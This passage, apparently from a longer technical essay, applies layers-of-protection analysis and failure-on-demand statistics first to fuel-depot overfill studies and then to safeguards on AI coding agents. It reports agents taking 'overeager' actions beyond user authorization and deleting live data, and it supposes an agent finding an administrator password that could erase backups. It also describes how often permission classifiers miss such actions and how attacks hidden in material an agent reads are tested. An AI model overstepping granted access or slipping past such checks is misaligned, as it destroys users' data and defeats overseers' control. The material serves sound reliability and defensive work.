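*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example of an invented depot, using figures typical of the studies that companies send to HSE. Ships fill a petrol tank 50 times a year for 24 hours each time, so the tank is filling for 50 × 24 / 8,760 = 13.7% of the year. An overflow could cause an explosion that reaches the public, so the target frequency is one in ten million per year.

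The depot has three layers, each with a PFD of 0.1: a high-level alarm answered by the control room operator, a separate level check by a field operator, and an automatic trip. The conditional modifiers are 0.03 for calm weather, which lets a large vapour cloud form, and 0.8 for delayed ignition. Chambers assumes that somebody is always within range.

Suppose operators line up the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries. That makes 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 mistakes a year, and the frequency of an explosion from this cause is

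0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 in a million per year.

The same steps give a figure for each cause:

| Cause | Occurrences a year while filling | Layers credited | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 × 0.137 = 0.0137 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Operators line up the wrong tank | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
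| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.02 × 0.137 = 0.0027 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | About 22 |

The two equipment failures can happen at any time of year, so Chambers multiplies their frequencies by the share of the year spent filling. The human errors happen only during deliveries, so their frequencies need no such reduction. The alarm gets no credit against a stuck gauge because the alarm relies on that gauge.

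The target is 0.1 explosions per million years, so the depot needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1 / 21.9 = 0.0046, which is SIL 2. An analyst who considered each cause separately and took the worst would calculate 0.1 / 6 = 0.017 and buy a SIL 1 system. Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one cause.

In the example, Chambers counts the field operator's check and the automatic trip as separate layers. They are not independent, because the operator stops an overflow by setting off the trip, so both layers fail if the trip is broken. Without credit for the operator's check, the total is ten times higher and the depot needs a PFD of 0.00046, which is SIL 3, one level higher than with the credit.

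### Fifteen studies after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Companies with similar depots then used LOPA to decide how reliable their overfill protection should be, and sent the results to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) compared 15 of these studies for HSE's laboratory and examined seven in detail. It relied on the documents alone, without site inspections.

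Estimates of the accident's frequency with existing protection ranged from about 2 in 100 million per year to about 2 in 1,000, a factor of roughly 120,000. The highest estimate must contain an error, because it exceeds the frequency the same study estimated without protection, but the next highest is nearly as large. Even without those two and the lowest, the 12 remaining estimates differ by a factor of up to 190.

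Some of this spread reflects real differences between the depots, which stored different fuels, received them by ship, train or pipeline, and had different equipment. The lowest estimate came from a site that received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year, while one petrol site had 192 deliveries. But the estimated total frequency of initiating events was 0.00024 a year in the ethanol study and almost 12 a year in the petrol study, which is about 50,000 times higher. The number of deliveries accounts for a factor of about 14, which leaves a factor of more than 3,000 to explain.

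Much of the remaining gap comes from how the two studies treated human error. The ethanol study divided each mistake into small steps, took a low probability for each from a table in the standard, and multiplied them. It concluded that operators would fill the wrong tank about once in 7,000 years. The petrol study used a method that adjusts error rates for working conditions, and concluded that staff would miscalculate a tank's free space nine times a year. Chambers and colleagues found the ethanol study's frequencies too low and thought the petrol study's might be too high. The petrol company could have checked its estimate against its delivery records, where nine such mistakes a year should show up.

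Other faults recurred across the studies:

- **Shared equipment.** The petrol study counted two alarms as separate layers although both ran through one controller. Another study listed the failure of a level gauge as a cause, then credited alarms from the same gauging system with preventing the overflow.
- **Generic data.** All 15 studies relied on the standard's tables without enough justification. One took its ignition probability from blowouts on offshore platforms. The petrol study borrowed some error rates from an official example whose numbers were made up to demonstrate the method.
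- **Credit for things that were not layers.** One study multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, reducing the estimate tenfold.
- **Protection that did not exist yet.** The petrol study credited two leak detectors that the company might install. With them, an overflow had a 1.9% chance of going unnoticed; without them, 75%.

Such choices can change what a company has to build. When Chambers and colleagues put values they considered more realistic into the petrol study, the calculated frequency rose 21-fold and the required protection went from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions, could have revealed this. Only one of the 15 studies included one, and it varied a single assumption.

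### What a poor total can still show

Despite their faults, 11 of the studies recommended a new or better overfill system built to a safety integrity level. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position, given the problems they had found. A company may not need an accurate total to see that its protection is far from adequate.

The calculation can also rank the causes. In the worked example, the three human errors make up 82% of the total, so a better inlet valve would make little difference. In a study of a petrol-blending site, two years of records showed that operators misaligned valves about 0.76 times a year. The study suggested identifying the valves more clearly and checking each route before pumping.

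Writing the numbers down lets other people find mistakes in them. The blending study stated that the company tested a level sensor once a year but used a one-month interval in its calculation, which made the sensor look 12 times as reliable as it was. A reviewer could not have caught this if the study had only called the sensor "reliable".

The ranking is less trustworthy when inputs are wrong by different amounts, as they were for human error. It also leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, and none of the 15 studies explained how the analysts found their causes.

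Errors can also make a plant look more dangerous than it is. Beedle notes that a large site may have 200 control loops. If each had 0.1 dangerous failures a year, the standard's figure, one would fail about every two and a half weeks, which operators would surely notice. Beedle warns that such cautious figures can lead companies to spend heavily on protection that hardly reduces the real risk.

### What later guidance changed

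HSE's guidance, published later in 2009, addressed many of these faults. HSE advised analysts to look for causes systematically, with help from the people who fill the tanks, and to include a sensitivity analysis. It chose not to suggest values for the conditional modifiers, because people had copied published figures without reading the caveats. Under the guidance, a check by a second person earns credit only if analysts can convincingly explain what would alert the checker to an error that the first person missed.

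The record must let an outsider follow the analysis and see the evidence for each number. It must also state assumptions about how the site operates, so that people can tell when they stop being true. If the depot in the worked example doubled its deliveries, its human errors would double too, even with the same equipment.

In a second review, *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) examined studies that UK depots had prepared under this guidance. They found more supporting evidence but many of the same faults. In one study, two operators checked the same tank level. The analyst gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million, although people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. HSE's specialists considered 0.001 very low even for one operator. Another company's engineer did not know where its error rates came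 from, only that staff had always used them. Chambers and Pearson do not count the faults, so their paper cannot show how much the studies improved.

Bridges and colleagues, writing in 2026 from their experience as consultants, still describe unvalidated figures from lists as a major problem. They believe companies should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, including each time somebody finds a layer not working. They estimate that the actual number is about two, which leaves most companies with little data of their own.

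### Fault trees for layers that share parts

Multiplying PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. When they do not, Bridges and colleagues require a different method, such as a fault tree, which is a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

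Suppose an alarm with an operator and an automatic trip both work by closing the same valve. The valve sticks on 2% of demands, and the rest of each layer fails on 8%. Each layer therefore has a PFD of about 0.1, and multiplying the two gives about 0.01. In a fault tree, the protection fails if the valve sticks OR if the other parts of both layers fail:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.026.

The true figure is nearly three times the LOPA figure. The tree also shows that even perfect sensors and operators could not bring the PFD below 0.02, so the depot should spend its money on a second valve.

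A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part, and bad data makes its results unreliable too. The petrol study used one to calculate that the gauge and operator would fail together only twice in 10,000 deliveries. Chambers and colleagues rejected this figure because the standard doesn't allow an ordinary control system to be credited with that much reliability. HSE also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the harder it is to make sure its assumptions stay true.

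A company can avoid the extra work by giving no credit to a layer that shares parts with another, but it may buy protection it does not need. In an example from Beedle, a pressure controller could protect a vessel when the level controller fails, but both belong to the same control system. The vessel needs a SIL 2 trip if the pressure controller gets no credit, but only a SIL 1 trip if it does. Beedle argues that the controllers are independent enough if they use separate input and output cards. The company could test that claim with a fault tree if it knew how often the cards and the shared processor fail.

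## Measuring how often a protective layer fails

Every layer of protection analysis (LOPA) or fault tree needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for each layer. For a valve, engineers calculate it from how often such valves break and how often someone tests them. This method misses the main weakness of a permission check on an AI agent, which is that the check can run for years without breaking and still let the same dangerous command through every time.

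### Parts that break between tests

For equipment whose faults can stay hidden between tests, such as a shutdown valve, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simple approximation:

average PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that would stay hidden, and T is the time between proof tests. Suppose valves of one type stick once in 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02 a year, and a plant tests its valve once a year. The chance that the valve has stuck rises from almost zero just after a test to about 2% just before the next one. An emergency could come at any point in the year, so the average PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing the valve every three months would reduce it to 0.0025.

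HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* points out that such calculations typically assume that the test reveals every dangerous fault and that somebody then repairs it in time. *Safety*, an Automation.com article, explains that real tests find only a fraction of dangerous failures, called the test's *coverage*. If the yearly test finds 80% of the valve's faults and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after 15 years, the average PFD is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (0.02 × 15 / 2) = 0.038, nearly four times the first figure.

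### Rules that fail on particular inputs

Because software does not stick or corrode, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models protective software as having the same chance of failure on every demand.

That chance is an average over the cases the software meets, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the online shop's server blocks every command that deletes a table but allows commands that overwrite one with blanks. If 5% of the agent's destructive mistakes are overwrites, the rule has a PFD of 5%. If the agent gets a new job in which half of its destructive mistakes are overwrites, the same rule has a PFD of 50%.

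Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random at the same rate. Predictable failures are easier to guard against. Once the shop knows that its rule misses overwrites, it can add a rule that covers them.

### Challenge tests

In a *challenge test*, testers plant destructive errors and count how many a protective layer misses. The test also needs harmless cases, because a layer that blocked everything would miss no errors.

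Wu, Chen and colleagues built such a test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) for programs that approve or block a coding agent's commands. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy a website, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

A layer that performs poorly can look good if only one kind of error is counted. Qwen3Guard, a general safety model, stopped none of the safe twins, but it also stopped none of the dangerous commands. TS-Guard, a model that rates tool calls, blocked 8.8% of each, so its decisions did not distinguish dangerous tools from harmless ones.

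Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records its effects. An AI approver then decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state. Caper blocked 1% of the safe twins and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval.

The 7.8% understates Caper's PFD because the agent caused no harm in 28% of the tasks even without an approver, and those tasks may have placed no demand on the layer. Dividing the harm rate with an approver by the rate without one gives a better estimate of 7.8 / 71.6, or about 11%.

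### What a clean record proves

Suppose a layer misses nothing in *n* trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. The approximation is called the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

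| Claim about the PFD | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Showing that a layer fails less than 1 time in 100 takes about 300 trials if there are no misses and about 475 if there is one. If engineers fix the layer after a miss and rerun the same cases, a clean run shows only that they have fixed those cases, so they have to start the count again with new ones.

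Waghmare and Sufi's session guard flagged 29 of 29 attack actions, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 10%. Tripathi and colleagues tested motor checks in 200 trials and saw no unsafe command, which gives a limit of 1.5%. Both limits are too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the demands the layer will meet in use.

The 29 actions all came from one model, and only from attacks the researchers could trace. The 200 motor trials repeated 50 scenarios with four models. For fixed code, they are closer to 50 independent trials, which gives a limit of about 6%. The 102 dangerous tasks in Caper's test have a similar weakness because they are variations on 13 projects.

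Representative test cases are hard to find even for ordinary software. exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved* explains that an international standard's table of how many tests are required assumes that testers sample the inputs uniformly. Testers can't sample an agent's mistakes this way because nobody has a list of all the mistakes it might make.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

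Anthropic has published error rates for the AI classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode:

| Test cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |

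The 17% is the most relevant figure for honest mistakes, but it comes from the fewest cases. Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's shared history.

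The classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stage flags, reduced the false stops to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Auto mode does much worse on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 253 actions from tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. It missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and stopped 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of cases and do not dispute Anthropic's figure.

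In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. This does not show an improvement on the earlier 17% either, because the commands in the August experiment were clearly dangerous, while the earlier 52 actions could pass for reasonable problem-solving.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. The attacks hid hostile instructions in material that the agent read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If every attempt is treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.4%. But ten runs of one attack are likely to turn out alike, and counting each attack once raises the limit to about 4%. The test also reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks switched off.

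### Layers that miss the same cases

Two layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. The *beta-factor model* allows for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable both layers, and that the rest are independent. For two layers with the same PFD *p*,

joint PFD = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

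If *p* is 0.1 and β is 0.2, the joint PFD of two layers is 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. Adding a third layer with the same shared weakness lowers it only to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also includes β in its formulas for duplicated equipment.

Nobody has a well-tested value of β for AI layers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when an AI reviewer sees only the code, without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer and an AI coder from the same family will together miss nearly as much as either would alone. That amounts to a β near 1. The argument is theoretical, but measurements also find a lot of overlap.

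In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the last. All ten agents failed the same 16% of chains, or about 45, on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have been expected to fail fewer than one chain. The overlap is partly due to some chains being harder than others, so it can't be used as the β for an agent and its reviewer.

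The models were also poor at reviewing finished code. Cuadron and Gupta found that the models judged it correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%.

Using a reviewer model from another company may not do much to avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on HELM, a collection of benchmark tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

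Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also understate how often a large group does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%.

In Anthropic's experiment, human testers and auto mode, an AI classifier, judged the same 1,053 commands, so the failures they shared can be counted directly. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

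Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. In Wu and colleagues' test, a reviewer that judged each command from the conversation alone blocked 62% of the safe twins, and 18% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the same model could also see what each command had done, it blocked 1% of the safe twins, and 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

### Testing again after a change

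Engineers test a valve on a schedule because it can stick at any time. An AI classifier also needs a new test whenever the model, its instructions, the agent's tools or the agent's job changes. When Wu and colleagues replaced Caper's approver with a weaker model, the share of dangerous tasks that resulted in harm rose from 8% to 33%.

A change that improves a protective layer overall can still make it miss attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week trial, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. When retested on attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. After each change, a company should therefore rerun its old challenge cases as well as try new ones.

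A software layer can also stop working without anyone noticing, like the 67 automatic checks that ran empty code in the personal assistant described earlier. The formula for valves applies to this kind of failure. Suppose an update disconnects the shop's deletion check once every two years on average. With a monthly test, the chance that the check is disconnected when the shop needs it is 0.5 × (1/12) / 2, or about 2%. A program could try a forbidden deletion on a dummy table every day and raise an alarm if the server allowed it, which would reduce the chance to about 0.07%. Neither figure includes forbidden deletions that the check misses while it is working.

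Backups need proof tests too. A *restore drill* tests a backup by rebuilding the data from it. If the shop's backups silently break once every four years on average, a yearly drill leaves a 12.5% chance that they are broken when the shop needs them. A monthly drill reduces that chance to about 1%.

A drill can also miss problems because it tests too little. Restoring one file will not reveal that the whole database takes three days to restore, or that the agent's password can delete the backups. The shop should restore everything to a separate server, compare the result with the live data and time the restore. It should also confirm that the backup server rejects a delete command sent with the agent's password.

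### Rare and constant demand

HSE restricts its formula for average PFD to layers that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per proof test. If demands come more often, an accident may reveal a broken layer before the next test does.

An agent's protective layers may face demands every day. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, five of them dangerous, and a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic first reported. On average, 0.85 dangerous actions get through each day, or about 310 a year. The classifier also makes about 200 false stops a day and about four correct ones. At a small firm whose agent attempts one dangerous action every two years, the same classifier would let one through about every 12 years.

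For layers in frequent use, the standard limits failures per hour instead of failures per demand. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* gives the minimum requirement as no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To meet this with five dangerous actions a day, the classifier could miss only about one in 21,000. By the rule of three, the company would need more than 60,000 trials without a miss to show that the classifier is this reliable. The company would probably do better to reduce the number of dangerous actions that reach the classifier, for example by removing passwords the agents do not need.

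## A worked analysis of an agent with access to production data

Engineers could apply layers of protection analysis to an agent much as they do to a petrol tank. Suppose the online shop's agents run 10,000 tasks a year on systems that hold live orders. In one task in 2,000, an agent tries to delete data the shop needs, which makes five wrong deletions a year. Four layers could prevent a permanent loss:

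| Layer | How it works | Chance of missing a wrong deletion | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change preview | An engineer reads what the agent plans to delete and can refuse | 0.1 | Invented |
| Action classifier | An AI model checks the command before it runs | 0.17 | Anthropic's test on 52 real actions |
| Delayed deletion | The server hides the data for 48 hours before erasing it | 0.05 | Invented |
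| Backup restore | Staff rebuild the data from a copy | 0.02 | Invented |

The number of tasks and the rate of wrong deletions are invented too, so only the 0.17 comes from a measurement.

If the layers fail independently, the expected number of permanent losses a year is

5 × 0.1 × 0.17 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000085,

or about one in 12,000 years.

### Layers that fail together

The shop's layers depend on each other and on the initiating event, so they break the independence rule that Jahanian (2025) restates in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*.

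Suppose an agent mistakes a table of live orders for test data and describes its plan as "remove old test orders". The engineer sees that description in the preview and the classifier receives it as input, so the mistake that causes the deletion also undermines both checks.

One administrator's password can bypass the delay by erasing hidden data immediately, and it can also delete the backups. An agent that finds this password, as the PocketOS agent found a token, could defeat both layers.

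A cautious analyst would credit only the weaker layer in each pair:

5 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0425 losses a year,

or about one in 24 years. That is 500 times worse than the first answer, for the same agents and the same four layers.

This may be too cautious, because two layers cannot both miss a deletion more often than the better one misses it. If the individual rates are right and the two pairs are independent of each other, the worst possible result is 5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01 losses a year, or one in 100 years. The reason to credit the weaker layer is the shared fault, which makes the better layer's rate doubtful. For example, the 0.02 for the backup might account for damaged copies but not for an agent that deletes them.

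The analysis could also be too optimistic, because the two failures in a pair may be linked. If an agent deletes a few hundred scattered rows, the engineer may overlook them in the preview, and it may take more than 48 hours for anyone to notice they are gone.

### What a separate credential would buy

The shop could move its backups to an account that neither the agents nor the administrator's password can open. The backup would then earn its own credit:

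5 × 0.17 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00085 losses a year,

or about one in 1,200 years, which is 50 times better. If a permanent loss would cost $2 million, another invented number, the expected cost falls from $85,000 a year to $1,700. The separate account is worth having if it costs less than about $83,000 a year to run.

Most of this gain would be lost if the two layers still shared even a rare cause of failure. Suppose that in one wrong deletion in 200, another event, such as the hosting company closing the shop's whole account, defeats both the delay and the backup. The two layers then fail together in about 0.6% of wrong deletions instead of 0.1%, and the shop can expect a loss about once every 200 years.

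A restored backup may also be incomplete. Jahanian distinguishes functions that prevent an accident from those that only reduce its consequences, and recommends estimating a frequency for each level of harm. The shop's nightly backup only reduces the consequences. A separate credential makes it much less likely that the shop loses everything, but the shop would still lose up to a day's orders about once in 24 years.

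The preview and the classifier are also worth separating. A program could write the preview by querying the live server and counting the rows, so that the engineer no longer depends on the agent's description. If that made the preview independent of the classifier, losses would fall tenfold, to about one every 240 years.

### How many actions are irreversible

The best data on how often agents take irreversible actions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

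Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 100-call task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service.

The share also helps check the shop's invented error rate. If each task takes 50 calls, the agents make 500,000 calls a year, about 4,000 of them irreversible. Five wrong deletions would then be one mistake per 800 irreversible actions. If only a tenth of those actions are deletions, one deletion in 80 is wrong, and an engineer could compare that rate with the shop's own records.

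Anthropic's figures cover only its own models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the customer's system, so it could miss a backup that made a deletion recoverable. Some calls came from tests with no real consequences. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

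### How often agents make the mistake

The evidence on the initiating event is weaker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, which includes deleted code branches and attempted migrations against a live database. The published examples confirm that such mistakes happen, but they don't include the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate.

Tests and session records do not give the rate either. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs, but its test tasks may be riskier than ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. Errors in operating the computer, such as using a wrong path or target, were the rarest type of problem, at 2.87%, and most such errors delete nothing. Agents corrected about a fifth of these errors themselves, often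 because an error message exposed the mistake at once.

It is more useful to ask what makes the mistake likely. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests. Each test had a version with the reported hazard, and nearly all had one without it. In the Replit case, the hazard was a test suite that used the live database, and the safe version used a temporary one. Across all the tests, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it. Where the reported mistake was acting on the wrong target, the range was 17% to 21%.

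If agents make the mistake in 20% of the tasks that contain a hazard, five wrong deletions a year imply about 25 hazardous tasks. The shop can look for these hazards by searching for test programs that connect to live data or passwords that open both systems. Removing the hazards from 20 of the 25 tasks would cut expected wrong deletions from five a year to one without changing any of the four layers.

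The 20% figure may be too high for other hazards, because the tests came from cases in which an agent had already failed. News reports are unreliable evidence of what went wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of 253 incident records, and two more contradicted their sources. One of those two concerned the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show, apparently the case that Tom's Hardware attributed to an agent. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

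### Changing one input at a time

The layers' rates are uncertain too. A 5% miss rate for a 48-hour delay assumes that people notice missing data after 16 hours on average, which is plausible for an order table but not for an archive. The preview's rate of 0.1 looks optimistic, because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands. That does not affect the one-in-24-years result, which assumes the preview catches nothing.

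The classifier's rate matters more, and it rose to 81% in the harder test by Ji and colleagues. The table shows how the result changes with this rate and with other inputs:

| Change to the calculation with shared faults | Losses a year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0425 | 24 years |
| The classifier misses 81% | 0.20 | 5 years |
| People take 30 days on average to notice any deletion | 0.80 | 15 months |
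| The shop removes 20 of its 25 hazards | 0.0085 | 120 years |
| The backups get a separate credential | 0.00085 | 1,200 years |

### Using loud failures to test the model

The shop would need decades to check the prediction of one permanent loss in 24 years, but it can check the model's predictions of more frequent events sooner. Of five wrong deletions a year, the checks should block 5 × 0.83 = 4.15. The other 0.85 should reach the database, and staff should recover about 0.81 of them during the delay. If the shop records each event and alerts an engineer, it should see almost five blocked or recovered deletions a year, or about 117 for every permanent loss.

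This ratio depends only on the layers. If the combined layers miss a fraction *q* of wrong deletions, the ratio is

(1 − q) / q.

Here *q* is 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Doubling the number of mistakes doubles both the loud failures and the losses, so their ratio stays the same. In the first calculation, with four independent layers, the ratio would be about 59,000.

The shop can use the log to tell these two versions apart long before a loss. Over three years, the version with shared faults predicts that 2.6 wrong deletions will get past the preview and the classifier, while the independent version predicts 0.26. If wrong deletions occur at random, the chance of at least three getting through is 47% in the first version and 0.2% in the second. If three did get through, the shop would have good reason to reject the one-in-12,000-years figure, even if it had recovered the data every time.

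Other patterns point to different faults:

| Blocked in a year | Recovered in a year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | About 1 | The model fits so far |
| 0 | About 5 | The preview and classifier are not working |
| About 40 | About 8 | Agents make ten times as many mistakes as assumed, so expect a loss every two or three years |
| 0 | 0 | Agents make few mistakes, or nobody detects them |

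The last row is the hardest to interpret. If the model were right, the chance of a year without any blocked deletions would be only 1.6%, so such a year is evidence against the model. But the log alone cannot show whether the agents are better than assumed or the detection is worse. A wrong deletion that passes both checks and goes unnoticed leaves no entry in either column.

The shop could run challenge tests to tell the difference. It could also compare its order table with the card company's payment records, which would expose missing orders that no check had flagged.

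Somebody also has to identify the real mistakes in the log. Gusto, which uses auto mode, sees at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions, according to Anthropic. If each of the shop's tasks were one session, about 1,000 sessions a year would have blocked actions, and an engineer would have to find the four or so wrong deletions among them. Counting every block as a prevented disaster would make the protection look far better than it is.

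Logs contain too few cases to test the later layers well. To show with 95% confidence that the delay misses fewer than 5% of wrong deletions, the shop would need 59 recoveries without a failure. At 0.85 cases a year, that would take about 70 years. Restore drills and planted deletions can supply the same number of trials in weeks.

### Two published frameworks

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different calculation. Its example is a robot in a care home that checks on residents and brings them water. The first layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The second checks that conditions allow the plan, for example that a room is open to visitors. The third controls movement and prevents collisions. Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before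 it.

The robot is safe only if all three layers work, because each prevents a different kind of harm. A collision sensor cannot compensate for a failure to notice that a room is closed. With illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and independent failures, the chance that all three work is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787,

so something goes wrong 21% of the time. If the three layers had all guarded against the same harm, as the shop's do, they would all fail together only 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.04% of the time. An analyst therefore has to establish whether the layers back each other up before multiplying anything.

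Bensalem and colleagues give several formulas for the robot's safety. The simplest adds the three success rates and subtracts 2, which gives a minimum of 0.77 without assuming that the layers fail independently. Another multiplies the chances that each layer works when the earlier ones have worked. With invented values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers, it gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

The worked example contains two errors. The paper presents 0.830 as a minimum, but the formula behind it gives a maximum, and a formula the paper calls exact gives a lower value, 0.826. The 0.826 and the 0.857 also come from two formulas that should agree exactly, so the invented inputs are inconsistent. These errors do not undermine the argument for three layers, but the example cannot support a safety claim about a real robot.

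Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace a fault through a system and then calculate a score:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K.

Reachability is how exposed the path is to an attack, exploitability is how feasible the attack is, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. K is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. It resembles plant engineers' *risk reduction factor*, which is 1 divided by the PFD. Counting shared faults, the shop's layers have a risk reduction factor of about 118.

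In one example, a false sensor reading spreads through a warehouse robot's software and delays its decision to stop. The model estimates a 51% chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds with the controls in place. Its K of 1.5 implies a 77% chance without them. The robot's risk score is about 2.6 million, compared with about 970,000 for a banking agent. These scores have no unit, such as dollars or injuries, and Karim and colleagues advise using them only for comparison. The inputs are default values that nobody has checked against real systems, and the model treats the factors in the numerator as independent.

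The framework's strength is that it derives K from a model of how quickly a system moves between states such as compromised, detected, contained and recovered. The shop could use such a model to work out whether people will notice a deletion before the 48 hours expire. The model would need to cover a much longer period than 0.75 seconds, since the data cannot expire that quickly.

*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates risk while an agent is working. In its example, an agent plans to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The program calculates an 86% chance of staying safe, below the required 90%, and adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Unlike a yearly average, this estimate can reflect the current situation, but the agent may ignore the warning.

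### Whether the number is worth calculating

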